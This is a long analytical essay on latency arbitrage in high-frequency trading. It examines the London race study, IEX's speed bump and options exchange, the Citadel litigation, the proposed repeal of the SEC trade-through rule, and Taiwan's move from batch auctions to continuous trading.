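### Measuring the races in London

Ordinary market data list trades and successful cancellations, so they leave out everyone who lost a race. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) identifies the losers from the failure messages an exchange sends when a firm tries to snipe a quote that has gone or cancel one that somebody has already taken. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain all such messages from the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest British shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, about 2.2 billion messages.

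Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel quotes in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to follow so closely that its sender could not have been reacting to the first. The time window they allowed for this averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would fall within even the longest window. The first winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most commonly by 5 to 10. In about 4% of races the loser's message reached the exchange first, but the winner's was processed first because of small random differences in processing time.

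The races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for about 22% of the day's trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, or half the smallest possible price change, and more than a fifth of races lost the winner money when valued a second later.

Six firms accounted for over 80% of both the wins and the losses. This fits the model, in which equally fast firms take turns winning and slower firms almost never win. The head of an American trading firm told one of the researchers that seven firms were in the "lead lap" of the US race around that time. Snipers won about 90% of the London races, and firms cancelling their quotes won the rest.

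### What the races cost, and where the $5 billion comes from

Race profits were 0.42 basis points of all trading volume (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), or about £42,000 for every £1 billion traded. As a share of trading outside the races alone, they were 0.53 basis points. The average investor paid a little over 3 basis points to trade, so Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would cut this cost by 17%. They didn't observe such a fall, and the figure relies on the model's assumption that competing market makers would pass all their savings on to investors.

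Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated the worldwide estimate from London. Race profits there rose almost in line with trading volume from day to day, so the researchers applied the London rate of 0.42 basis points to the volume on the world's stock exchanges and got $4.8 billion for 2018. The result depends heavily on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest gap allowed in a race | Race profits, in basis points of volume | Worldwide estimate for 2018 |
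|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 0.20 | $2.3 billion |
| Main method, up to 500 microseconds | 0.42 | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 0.74 | $8.4 billion |

The estimate does not account for differences between countries, such as how many exchanges trade the same share. It also leaves out futures, currencies, government bonds and options, where firms may have as much to race for. Rosenbaum states that investors lose "more than $5 billion each year", but a single-exchange study from 2015 cannot support so firm a claim. The estimate is good evidence that the total is in the billions, but not that it is above or below $5 billion.

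### Can a slow market maker stay?

A firm can stay slow in the model, but it won't make a profit. An appendix by Aquilina and colleagues shows that a slow firm can quote the same spread as the fast ones. In the example, it would collect $900 an hour from investors but lose $900 by losing all ten races. It would break even before paying for staff or an office, while five fast firms would each make $80 after paying for speed.

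The London data show a similar gap. The next table compares the six firms that won the most races with everyone else. It covers the quotes that other traders accepted, valued against the market price ten seconds later.

| | Top six firms | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of race volume that traded against their quotes | 42% | 58% |
| How often they tried to cancel when a race involved their quotes | 35% | 8% |
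| Result on quotes taken in races (basis points) | −1.70 | −1.93 |
| Result on quotes taken outside races (basis points) | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| Overall result (basis points) | −0.09 | −0.30 |

The groups differ overall by about £22,000 per £1 billion traded. This difference is more informative than the losses themselves, because whether the results are above or below zero depends partly on measuring them over ten seconds. Results for large shares look slightly better over one second.

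A fast firm loses almost as much as a slow one when a sniper hits its quote. The fast firm's main advantage is that it can also snipe other firms. The top six firms did about 80% of the trading against others' quotes in races. A slow market maker bears the losses from racing without earning any of the winnings.

It can respond by widening its quotes. In the example, doubling *h* to two cents would bring in $1,800 an hour from investors and reduce the losses to $800, if the investors stayed. But widening works well only if rivals do it too, because exchanges fill the best price first and investors would go to a rival who still charged one cent. The wider quote would trade mostly after the better ones had gone, which often happens just as the price is jumping.

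Offering fewer shares is easier for a market maker to do alone. A sniper takes the whole quote, while many investors want only part of it. If most investors want 200 shares, a market maker that offers 200 instead of 1,000 keeps most of its customers and cuts its loss per snipe from $90 to $18. Large investors then find fewer shares available at the best price.

A slow firm can also specialise in securities that attract few races. In London, shares in the FTSE 250, the index of the 250 largest companies after the FTSE 100, averaged 70 races a day each, and a quarter of them had almost none. The firm could instead trade away from public exchanges and quote prices to one customer at a time, which leaves no open offer for a sniper to hit.

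A market maker that wants time to check its own decisions can also choose whether to delay new quotes or cancellations. If it delays new quotes, it loses its place in the queue, because the exchange fills earlier orders first at any given price. If it delays cancellations, every outdated quote stays exposed for longer. Delaying new quotes should cost much less than delaying cancellations when prices are jumping.

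### Market makers who paid, and one who left

Some of these ways to avoid the race are unavailable in the American options market. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. One share can have hundreds or thousands of options with different prices and dates, and a change in the share's price can make all of their quotes outdated. American exchanges list about 1.5 million options but only about 11,000 shares and similar securities. All options trading takes place on exchanges, and market makers supply more than 99% of the open orders and quotes.

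In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, considered a new options exchange with a speed bump. Five options market makers wrote that latency arbitrage was common and costly. Rosenbaum recounts that one spent at least $10 million a year "to merely reduce, but not eliminate" such losses. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had forced it to leave the business. Others said they widened their quotes or offered less.

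These costs favour large firms. Citadel Securities, which challenged the new exchange in court, handles about 30% of options trading in the United States by volume. If a firm with 1% of the volume needs the same $10 million system, it pays thirty times as much per trade.

The letters came from firms that supported the proposal, and most had something to gain from it. Investors Exchange (IEX), the company behind the new exchange, presented evidence that the number of options market makers had fallen and that their spreads had almost doubled in ten years. Latency arbitrage would explain both, but so might other changes in the market. Citadel objected that the SEC had no measurements of latency arbitrage in options. The court replied that the law didn't require any, and that nobody had produced evidence that the problem was absent. The court was judging whether the SEC's conclusion was reasonable,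 which is a much lower standard than the London study had to meet. Still, Volant says a speed race drove it out, and arguments about competitive selection rarely include such evidence from a named firm.

### Who benefits from fast trading?

Trading by computer has also made markets cheaper to use. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reviews early studies which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. Other work found that high-frequency traders tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, which helps make prices more accurate. High-frequency traders didn't start the crash of May 2010, but they made it worse.

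This is a good argument against going back to human traders on an exchange floor, but a weaker one for the race in microseconds. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs appears to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when computers were replacing people. The race got much faster after that. A market maker that can change its quotes in a few milliseconds instead of a few seconds can safely offer better prices. But if it and all its rivals then go from ten microseconds to five, investors get no further benefit in the model. Studies of automation as a whole can't separate these two changes.

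Most investors don't need such speed. Someone who buys a share to keep for ten years accepts a price already on display and has no open offer to protect. The SEC found that only a few firms can aim their orders at the microseconds when prices are out of line. Citadel argued that ordinary investors' orders might also cluster in those moments, but Rosenbaum notes that Citadel offered no evidence.

A large investor is more exposed if it tries to save the spread by posting its own offers and waiting for somebody to accept them. A sniper can hit those offers too, and some of the slow quotes in the London races probably belonged to such investors. But these investors can tolerate losing some races, because they wanted to trade anyway and would otherwise have paid the spread.

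At the London rate for trading outside races, an investor who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 53 pence because of other traders' races. A pension fund that trades £10 billion a year pays about £534,000 a year. In a letter to the SEC, a group of eight pension funds and other institutional investors called latency arbitrage a "tax on liquidity". Such investors would do more to lower that tax by supporting a different kind of exchange than by buying faster computers.

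## Has the IEX speed bump lasted, and does it work?

Investors Exchange (IEX) opened as a stock exchange in 2016 with a speed bump of 350 microseconds. Other exchanges could still process orders as fast as possible, so IEX took the risk of slowing down alone. Ten years later it still has the speed bump, and its share of trading has grown. The delay may not be the only reason, because American rules also make other exchanges respect the prices on IEX. The SEC has proposed repealing the rule that requires this for shares.

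### What happens in 350 microseconds

Every order sent to IEX travels through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable before it reaches the computer that matches buyers with sellers. Price data from other exchanges doesn't go through the coil. As Rosenbaum explains, IEX can therefore often correct an outdated quote while a sniper's order is still in the cable.

Suppose a share's price rises on another exchange. A sniper with a fast connection gets an order to IEX in 185 microseconds, while the new price takes 341 microseconds to reach IEX's own computers. These are the shortest and longest travel times between the New Jersey data centres.

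| Microseconds after the price change | What happens at IEX |
|---|---|
| 185 | The sniper's order arrives and enters the coil |
| 341 | News of the price change arrives without passing through the coil |
| 341 to 535 | IEX's software has time to cancel or reprice the outdated quote |
| 535 | The sniper's order leaves the coil and finds the old price gone |

Without the coil, the sniper would win by 156 microseconds. Even an order that reached IEX instantly would leave the coil at 350 microseconds, 9 microseconds after the news arrived.

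The market maker's own messages go through the coil too. If it tried to cancel the quote itself, its message would be delayed as long as the sniper's, and the two would race as they do on any other exchange. IEX changes the result by repricing the quote itself, without the delay, so a market maker can get this protection without buying the fastest equipment.

The delay is too short for anyone at IEX or the trading firms to reflect on an order while it is in the coil. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, roughly 700 times as long as the delay.

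The protection depends on how well the formula predicts price changes. If the formula misses a change, the market maker has to race the sniper as usual. If it gives a false alarm, an investor may lose a price that was accurate. The formula for options is in IEX's rulebook, and IEX can't change it without filing a proposal with the SEC. This stops IEX from deciding case by case which quotes to protect, but it also lets snipers study the formula and look for price changes it misses.

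### From hidden orders to options

When the SEC approved IEX as an exchange in 2016, IEX repriced only hidden orders, which other traders cannot see. Displayed quotes had the delay but not the repricing, and IEX later produced figures suggesting that the delay alone did little to protect them. About 24% of the trading on IEX took place during the 0.007% of the trading day (about 1.6 seconds) when its software detected that a price was about to change.

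In 2020 the SEC approved an order type called D-Limit, which extended the repricing to displayed orders. Citadel Securities challenged the approval, but the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in 2022. The 24% figure helped persuade the court, which reasoned that a trader could hit those two-millisecond moments so often only through incredible luck or incredible technology.

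The SEC approved IEX Options in September 2025. The new exchange has the same coil, but only market makers can use its optional repricing tool, the Options Risk Parameter. The tool monitors quotes on eleven other exchanges. When it predicts that a price will move against a market maker, it cancels the market maker's quote or moves it to the predicted price. Citadel went to court again, this time in the Eleventh Circuit, and lost on 29 May 2026.

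IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, about six months later than IEX (2025) had announced. According to IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays*, the exchange planned to add securities in six groups, the last on 30 October. Even on that schedule, the full list would have traded for only five weeks by early December, too little time to show whether market makers quote better prices there.

The stock exchange has a longer record. Markets Media's *IEX Moves Toward Q1 2026 Launch for Options Exchange* put its share of the American market at more than 2.5%, and Rosenbaum, citing the SEC's order of September 2025, put it at about 3%. By the third quarter of 2026 it was above 4%, according to OCC (2026), the clearing house that settles American options trades. IEX had about 8.5% of the trading on exchanges, about twice its share of the whole market, because roughly half of all share trading takes place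 elsewhere, for example inside brokers' own systems.

The delay has not driven customers away, but at least 91% of on-exchange trading still goes to IEX's competitors. IEX's growth alone can't show whether traders came for the speed bump, the fees or something else.

### Can an investor rely on a price that may move?

Suppose a market maker on IEX Options offers an option at $2.00. If the software predicts that the option's value will rise to $2.10, it withdraws or raises the offer before a sniper can buy. If the value is about to fall to $1.90, the offer stays at $2.00, and anyone who buys at that price overpays. Citadel called this a one-sided privilege, arguing that market makers could attract orders with a good price and then back away from it.

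The Eleventh Circuit answered that backing away means refusing a trade after the exchange has matched the orders. On IEX, an order can't match with anything until it leaves the coil. If the quote has changed by then, no match occurs, just as when a market maker on another exchange cancels a quote in time. The software also withdraws outdated quotes whether or not anyone is trying to trade with them.

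This answers the legal question better than the practical one. An investor who tries to trade at a displayed price of $2.00 and goes unfilled will not care much whether a match occurred. The rival exchange MEMX (2025) called such prices "maybe quotations" and complained that brokers would have to send orders to them anyway. How much these failed trades matter depends on how often they happen to people who aren't sniping.

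IEX estimated that the tool would affect quotes for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For some options, it could affect them for up to 0.2% of the day, or about 47 seconds. If orders arrived at random moments, fewer than 1 in 100,000 would therefore meet an affected quote on average, and up to 1 in 500 for the most affected options.

Citadel objected that orders don't arrive at random, and that the SEC should have counted orders instead of time. The court replied that a count of orders would be misleading because it would include the snipers' orders, so a tool that prevented more sniping would appear to harm more orders.

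A count that separated snipers from other traders would address both sides' arguments. Citadel suggested that the SEC use its Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of American trading that takes in more than 400 billion records a day. The court didn't think the SEC had to build a statistical model of so much data within the 90 days the law allows for such a decision. That is a fair defence of the SEC, but the number is still unknown. If ordinary orders were ten times as likely to arrive in those moments as by chance, one in 50 would meet an affected quote in the worst options, while the average would stay below one in 10,000.

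### Do IEX's rivals suffer?

Citadel also argued that the repricing tool discriminated unfairly because only market makers could use it. The court accepted the SEC's reasoning that market makers face a risk that other traders don't, because they have to keep quoting prices on a great many options, and that everybody benefits if lower losses lead market makers to offer better prices.

Many other exchanges already protect market makers by cancelling all of a market maker's quotes on every option linked to the same share after a burst of trades. Nobody can then trade those options with that market maker until it sends new quotes. IEX's tool removes or reprices only the quotes that are out of date.

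Citadel also complained that other exchanges could not compete with one that had both a delay and a repricing tool, and that IEX was subsidising market makers who declined to modernise. The court answered the first complaint by pointing to IEX's stock exchange, which had used the same combination for years and still had only about 3% of the market. On the second, it said the SEC had grounds to regard the speed race as wasteful.

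Three options exchanges that described themselves as future direct competitors of IEX Options supported Citadel in court, while CTC, an options market maker, supported the SEC. Their positions fit their commercial interests, since firms that lose money to snipers want the delay and exchanges that might lose business to IEX do not.

The ruling shows that the delay can survive a determined legal challenge. It is weaker evidence that the delay works, because the court deferred to the SEC's predictions about better prices, which have to be tested against trading data.

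### What trading data show

The best opportunity to test the speed bump on shares came in 2016, when IEX moved shares to exchange trading in stages, in alphabetical order by ticker symbol. A ticker's place in the alphabet has little to do with how the share trades. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, Hu (2018) could therefore compare changes in shares that had already moved with changes over the same days in shares that had not. Market-wide events, such as a volatile week, would affect both groups.

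Trading costs fell on average after a share moved, and they fell more for shares that had already traded heavily on IEX. Adverse selection, the loss a trader suffers by dealing with someone who knows more about where the price is going, also fell. Sniping is one cause of this loss. Both results match the theory's predictions.

Hu found that price discovery, the process by which new information gets into prices, improved on average. But in shares with a lot of past trading on IEX, successive price changes became more closely related. This may mean that prices in those shares adjusted more gradually, because in a market that absorbs news at once, one price change should be little help in predicting the next.

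The alphabetical schedule rules out many, but not all, other explanations. IEX had previously been a dark pool, a private trading venue that doesn't display its orders. When a share moved to the exchange, brokers also had to start treating IEX's displayed prices as protected. Hu suggests that the improvement may be partly due to lower "sweep risk", the danger that a large order sent to several venues at once moves the price before all its parts arrive. The study measures the effect of IEX becoming an exchange with a speed bump, but doesn't isolate the effect of the 350-microsecond delay. It also predates D-Limit, so it doesn't test the repricing of displayed quotes.

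Khapko and Zoican (2021), in *Do Speed Bumps Curb Low-Latency Investment?*, isolated the effect of delays in a laboratory market where participants could pay to become faster. A delay that applied equally to everybody made no difference to spending on speed, which supports the theory. A delay that applied only to some messages cut that spending by about a fifth, which suggests that even this kind of delay has a limited effect. The participants weren't trading firms with cables to pay for, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

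### When a delay shifts losses to someone else

A speed bump can protect the quotes on one exchange and leave traders elsewhere worse off. For example, a fund might want 3,000 shares and see 1,000 offered at the same price on each of three exchanges, including IEX. It sends three orders at once, and each takes 200 microseconds to arrive. The orders at the other two exchanges trade immediately, and news of those trades reaches IEX 400 microseconds after the fund sent its orders. IEX's speed bump delays the third order by 350 microseconds, so it can't trade until 550. If IEX's software has taken the earlier trades as a sign that the price is rising, the last 1,000 shares may no longer be available at the old price.

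The fund's broker can avoid this by sending the IEX order 350 microseconds before the others, so that all three trade together. But the broker needs software that can time orders this precisely, and it needs to know exactly how long the delay lasts.

In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha made such timing much harder by holding most incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds. Orders that only added a sufficiently large new quote were not delayed, and market makers could also cancel their quotes without waiting. A fast market maker could therefore see a large order trade on other exchanges and withdraw its Alpha quote before the rest of the order arrived.

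*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2017) found that Alpha's delay helped the firms quoting there but raised costs for traders elsewhere. Alpha's market makers avoided the large, informed orders, so market makers on other exchanges received more of them. However, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews, Devani and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of Canada paper, found no evidence that Alpha's redesign changed trading costs across the whole market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so the effect of the delay is hard to isolate.

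IEX and Alpha both favour firms that display quotes, but Alpha rewarded speed in a way that IEX doesn't. A market maker on Alpha had to notice the other trades and cancel quickly, while IEX does this for all market makers, fast or slow. IEX's delay also has a fixed length, so brokers can plan around it. The Canadian results can't be assumed to apply to every speed bump, but they show that a study can't rely on an exchange's own figures and has to include the venues where the avoided orders go.

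### Exchanges that tried the same thing

IEX has had several imitators, with very different results.

| Exchange | Which orders wait | Length of the delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX | All | 350 microseconds | Kept since 2016 and extended to options |
| NYSE American | All | 350 microseconds | Adopted in 2017, dropped in 2019 |
| Cboe EDGA | Only those that would take a displayed price | 4 milliseconds | Refused by the SEC in 2020 |
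| Eurex (options) | Only those that would trade immediately | A few milliseconds at most | Introduced in 2019 and kept |

NYSE American is the most useful comparison. It belongs to the same group as the New York Stock Exchange, had far more money behind it than IEX, and copied IEX's delay to the microsecond, but it dropped the delay after about two years. A speed bump evidently doesn't attract enough business by itself to make any exchange want to keep it. But the delay was IEX's main reason to exist, and without it IEX would have been a small exchange with little to distinguish it from larger ones. NYSE's owners had other exchanges for customers who wanted speed and lost little by removing the delay.

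Cboe proposed a delay that would hold back traders who accepted displayed prices while letting market makers change their quotes at once. The SEC, the American regulator, stopped it before it could face competition, because Cboe had not shown that it would avoid unfair discrimination. Eurex, a German derivatives exchange under different rules, uses a similar one-sided delay. Whether a speed bump survives therefore depends on the regulator as well as on customers.

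### The rule that brings orders to IEX

American exchanges can't simply ignore a better price on IEX. Rule 611, which the SEC adopted in 2005, is meant to prevent trade-throughs. A trade-through occurs when a trading venue executes an order at a price "inferior to the price of a protected quotation" elsewhere (SEC, *Regulation NMS Reforms*, 2026).

Suppose IEX displays an offer to sell a share at $50.00, while the best offer on a larger exchange is $50.01. If a buyer's order reaches the larger exchange, that exchange normally can't fill it at $50.01. It has to send the order to IEX or another venue with the better price, or return it to the broker. With some exceptions, a small exchange can therefore win an order by displaying a better price, even if the broker dislikes its speed bump.

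The rule also limits how long a speed bump can be, because it protects only quotes that traders can access immediately. In 2016 the SEC decided that a very short deliberate delay was compatible with this requirement, and its staff treated anything under a millisecond as short enough. IEX's delay is about a third of a millisecond. An exchange that delayed orders long enough for a person to check them would have lost this protection for its quotes.

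Protection brings exchanges money as well as orders. To follow the rule, brokers have needed connections to the exchanges and their price data. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports the SEC's estimate that a broker connected to every exchange pays about $5.7 million a year for data and connections in two common uses. A combined feed of market prices also paid the exchanges more than $300 million in 2024. The formula for sharing this revenue awards half for quoting and half for trading, so an exchange can earn something from prices that seldom lead to a trade.

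Critics say the rule obliging brokers to connect to exchanges keeps too many small ones alive. Of the 17 exchanges that trade American shares, the three largest handle over 30% of the total dollar volume, and ten of the others have less than 1% each. IEX has more than 4% of all share trading, so it doesn't seem to survive only because brokers must connect to it. But it grew to that size while the rule was in force, so its record doesn't show how it would have done without the rule.

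### What happens if the rule goes

On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) argues that the rule has raised costs, restricted brokers' choices and encouraged trading to split among too many exchanges. The SEC also says markets no longer need the rule, because computers now connect them so well. Comments closed on 17 August. In October, after the agency had received about 1,200 comments, Jamie Selway, who runs the SEC's trading division, said the repeal was likely in the first quarter of 2027.

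Brokers would still have a duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for their customers, so they could not ignore a better price on IEX just because it was inconvenient. But Parker Poe's *SEC Proposal to Rescind Trade-Through Rule Garners Strong Response From Exchanges* (2026) explains that they would have more freedom to weigh price against speed, the certainty of a trade and total cost. IEX's delay and repricing could count against it on speed and certainty. Its supporters would have to show that orders sent there do better overall.

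The cost of connecting could also lead a broker to leave IEX. Gayed reports that a broker would save about $307,000 a year for each exchange it disconnected from. If trading on IEX saved customers a tenth of a cent per share, their savings would exceed that cost once the broker traded more than 307 million shares a year there. But the broker would pay for the connection while its customers received most of the benefit, so a small broker might leave even when its customers would prefer it to stay.

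The SEC expects the damage to be modest. It estimates that about four small or medium-sized brokers would disconnect from each of five small exchanges, costing those exchanges about $6.2 million a year in total. It doesn't expect any exchange to close, but thinks new and small ones would find it harder to grow. This could matter more for future speed bumps than for IEX's, because a new exchange with an unusual delay would have to persuade brokers to connect before it had any trading data to show them.

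The responses don't divide neatly between supporters and opponents of speed. Finance Magnates reported that Citadel urged the SEC to keep Rule 611, although Citadel had complained in court that brokers had to send orders to IEX Options. The two positions are compatible because Citadel had asked to remove protection only from IEX's repriced quotes. MEMX (2026) warned that repealing the rule without other changes would reduce the number of displayed shares. Long-Term Stock Exchange (2026), another small exchange, objected to using the formula for data revenue to cut the number of exchanges.

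That formula is also under review, and Selway expects recommendations on it by the end of 2027. Proposals on exchanges' trading fees and the smallest permitted price steps should come with the decision on Rule 611. IEX could therefore face several changes to its business within a year or so. The repeal covers only shares, and a separate plan would continue to protect quotes on IEX Options.

Repeal could also make longer delays possible, because exchanges would no longer have to keep their speed bumps under a millisecond to qualify for protection. An exchange could try a delay of ten milliseconds, or even a full second, if enough traders chose to wait. It would still need the SEC's approval, which Cboe failed to get for a four-millisecond delay.

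## What happened when a delay covered a whole market?

For decades the Taiwan Stock Exchange collected share orders and matched them in batches, so everyone had to wait for the next auction. This coordinated delay covered one of the world's 20 largest stock markets. Traders who dislike IEX's speed bump can send orders to a faster exchange, but Taiwan had no local rival that could win business by being faster. The exchange still shortened the delay repeatedly, and dropped it for ordinary trading on 23 March 2020.

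### A batch auction, step by step

An exchange that trades continuously handles each order as soon as it arrives. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders over an interval without executing any of them, then matches as many as it can at a single price. Suppose that these orders for one share arrive within five seconds:

- buyers want 300 shares at up to $10.02, 200 at up to $10.01 and 400 at up to $10.00;
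- sellers offer 200 shares for at least $9.99, 200 for at least $10.00 and 300 for at least $10.01.

The exchange works out how many shares could trade at each price.

| Price | Shares that buyers would take | Shares that sellers would supply | Shares that would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.99 | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| $10.00 | 900 | 400 | 400 |
| $10.01 | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| $10.02 | 300 | 700 | 300 |

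More shares can trade at $10.01 than at any other price, so everyone who trades gets that price, including the sellers who would have accepted $9.99. The sellers who asked for $10.01 offered 300 shares, but buyers need only 100 of them. If the exchange fills these orders in proportion to their size, each seller sells a third of its order. An order from the first millisecond of the interval has no priority over one from the last.

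If the value of the shares jumps to $100.10 while the market maker is still offering 1,000 of them at $100.01, a batch auction lets it cancel the offer at any time before the interval ends. If it doesn't cancel, several snipers will bid for the same shares, and one who bids $100.05 will lose to one who bids $100.06. Their bids push the price towards $100.10, so the market maker gets most of the gain.

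### How long does a batch need to be?

Speed still matters if news arrives just before an auction, because a fast trader may get an order in while a slower one has to wait for the next batch. Mavroudis (2019), in *Libra*, calculated how often this happens. If batches have length L, one trader is slower than another by d, and news is equally likely to arrive at any moment, the chance that both orders enter the same batch is

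(L − d)/L, as long as d is no greater than L.

When both orders fall in the same batch and are otherwise equal, each trader has an even chance of winning. If the batch length L is 2 milliseconds and the slower trader's lag d is 1 millisecond, the slower trader shares the batch half the time and wins a quarter of the races. The table shows how its chances improve with longer batches.

| Length of batch | How often a trader slower by 1 millisecond shares the batch | How often it wins |
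|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 50% | 25% |
| 3 milliseconds | 67% | 33% |
| 10 milliseconds | 90% | 45% |
| 100 milliseconds | 99% | 49.5% |
| 5 seconds | 99.98% | 49.99% |

A batch therefore has to last about ten times as long as the speed gap for the slower trader to win 45% of races. In the London races, the winner led by 79 microseconds on average, so a batch of 0.8 milliseconds would have been enough. Mavroudis adds that traders might still race to send orders just before the batch closes, and might ask for more shares than they want if they expect rationing.

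The main drawback of batch auctions is that no new price can form between them. Aldridge notes that news arriving just after one auction can't affect a trade until the next. With five-second intervals, orders that arrive at random wait 2.5 seconds on average, and futures on the same shares may move in the meantime. Longer intervals make prices more out of date, while very short ones bring back the speed race, so the best length is somewhere in between.

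### Taiwan's shrinking interval

Taiwan's stock exchange once traded in batches that lasted two minutes. By 2010 it had cut them to 25 seconds, and four more cuts took them to 20, 15, 10 and then 5 seconds in December 2014. In *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality*, Twu and Wang (2017) compared up to 89 large shares in the six months before and after each of these four cuts. Prices were most efficient at 25 seconds and most stable at 10, while liquidity (how easily investors could trade without moving the price) was best at 5. Combining the three measures, Twu and Wang ranked 5 seconds highest and estimated that about 2 seconds would be better still.

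Holding auctions every 5 seconds instead of every 25 meant five times as many auctions, but only 2.3 times as many that produced a trade. About 80% of auctions produced a trade at 25 seconds, compared with 37% at 5 seconds. When the next auction is five seconds away, a buyer can hold out for a better price.

*Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume* found that as the intervals between auctions shrank, institutions priced their orders more aggressively, while individuals became more cautious with large companies' shares. Fewer of the individuals' orders for those shares traded in the first auction they entered.

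### Why Taiwan switched

The pressure to adopt continuous trading came from abroad. The Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Continuous trading to be implemented on March 23, 2020* (2018) begins its explanation by noting that other major markets already traded continuously. The exchange's slides promoting the change, *推動全面逐筆交易* (2018), list alignment with international practice alongside efficiency and transparency. They also mention strategies that combine shares with derivatives such as futures, which already traded continuously in Taiwan.

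Trading on Taiwan's stock exchange fell in 2016 to its lowest level since 2006, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwanese Stock Market at the Juncture of Change* (2017). The exchange was looking for overseas investors and trying to persuade Taiwanese-owned companies abroad to list at home. Its chairman, Shih Jun-ji, wanted it to rival New York and London. It also planned to let trading firms put their computers next to its own, a service that is worth far more when arriving first matters.

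Everyone who traded shares in Taiwan had to trade in batches, but the requirement didn't apply in New York, London, Tokyo, Hong Kong or Singapore. Taiwan's exchange competed with those cities, so its delay was unilateral.

There is little sign, however, that batch auctions were driving investors away. According to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Taiwan capital market has made great progress in 2020* (2021), foreigners' share of the market's value rose from 16.3% in 2000 to 45%. The share was about 40% on the day of the switch (Taipei Times, 2020), so most of the growth happened under batch auctions. Alchian expected firms to copy successful ones, and Taiwan seems to have copied successful markets in the same way, though competition had not yet forced it to.

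The exchange also had to reassure its small investors, who did about 60% of the trading. In its slides, it argued that trading costs would discourage high-frequency firms, and that markets with a similar mix of investors already traded continuously. Anyone who found live prices too fast could watch a snapshot updated every five seconds.

### Did trading become cheaper?

Exchanges rarely switch from batches to continuous trading, so economists studied Taiwan's switch closely. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that costs rose, while Citadel Securities' *Market Lens* (2022) found that they fell. Citadel has an interest in the result because it makes its money trading fast in continuous markets, but the two studies also used very different methods.

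| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Shares studied | The 100 largest companies | All listed companies |
| Comparison market | Matched shares in South Korea | The Hong Kong exchange |
| Periods compared | November 2019 to January 2020, and May to July 2020 | The year before and the year after the switch |
| Measure of the spread | Under batches, the gap between the best unfilled buy and sell orders | Volatility over two minutes |
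| Trading costs | Up 5.1% | Down by NT$550 million to NT$1.36 billion a year |
| Trading volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

Indriawan and colleagues found that market makers' losses from adverse selection rose, as the theory of sniping predicts. The increase was 36% relative to the Korean shares, close to the third of adverse selection that Aquilina and colleagues attributed to races in London. The rest of the spread, which covers market makers' other costs and their profits, fell by 11%, perhaps because market makers could now adjust their holdings at any moment. This fall offset only part of the increase, so an investor buying NT$1 million of shares paid about NT$57 more.

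Citadel's saving is 0.08 to 0.2 basis points of the value traded, much smaller than the rise of about 1.1 basis points in the spread measured by Indriawan and colleagues. It also rests on a weaker measure. Batch auctions have no ordinary bid-ask spread, so both studies used a substitute. Indriawan and colleagues used the best unfilled orders, which at least show prices at which somebody was willing to trade. Citadel used volatility over two minutes, which also includes every price change caused by news and can fall because the news gets calmer.

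The timing was bad for a before-and-after comparison because several other changes could also have affected costs. A sell-off at the start of the pandemic had cut the value of Taiwanese shares by US$340 billion in two weeks. Taipei Times reported that a government fund had just pledged up to NT$500 billion to support the market, and that regulators had tightened the rules on short selling (bets that a price will fall). The exchange also introduced several new types of order on the same day as continuous trading.

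Citadel's "before" year includes the crash, which makes the year after the switch look calmer. Comparing Taiwan with Hong Kong corrects for this only if the crash affected both markets alike, and Citadel calculated its savings from the change in Taiwan alone. Indriawan and colleagues left February to April 2020 out of their main comparison and got similar results when they included those months. They also matched each company with a Korean one of similar size, trading volume and volatility. For large companies, their result is more reliable than Citadel's, although the new order types could still explain part of it.

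Smaller companies seem to have gained more. According to Aldridge's summary, Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) found that liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies, while the effect on large companies' price efficiency was marginal. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. Indriawan and colleagues studied only the 100 largest companies, but their results suggest the same pattern, because costs did not change overall in the least-traded third of their sample.

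Citadel reported the opposite pattern, with four to five times as many shares on offer in the 30 most-traded companies and slightly less than twice as many in the others. But Citadel counted the shares on offer at five prices, while Indriawan and colleagues counted only those at the best price and found slightly fewer. Both could be right, in which case an investor with a very large order might find trading easier even though most investors pay a little more.

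The studies all found that trading volume rose, though probably by less than Citadel says. Volume grew by 95% in Taiwan and by 80% in Hong Kong, and Citadel subtracted one figure from the other to get 15%. Dividing 1.95 by 1.80 gives an increase of about 8% relative to Hong Kong, much closer to the 5.8% that Indriawan and colleagues found. They think latency arbitrage probably caused the increase. Exchanges earn fees on every trade, including snipers' trades, so an exchange can profit from ending batches even when investors pay more.

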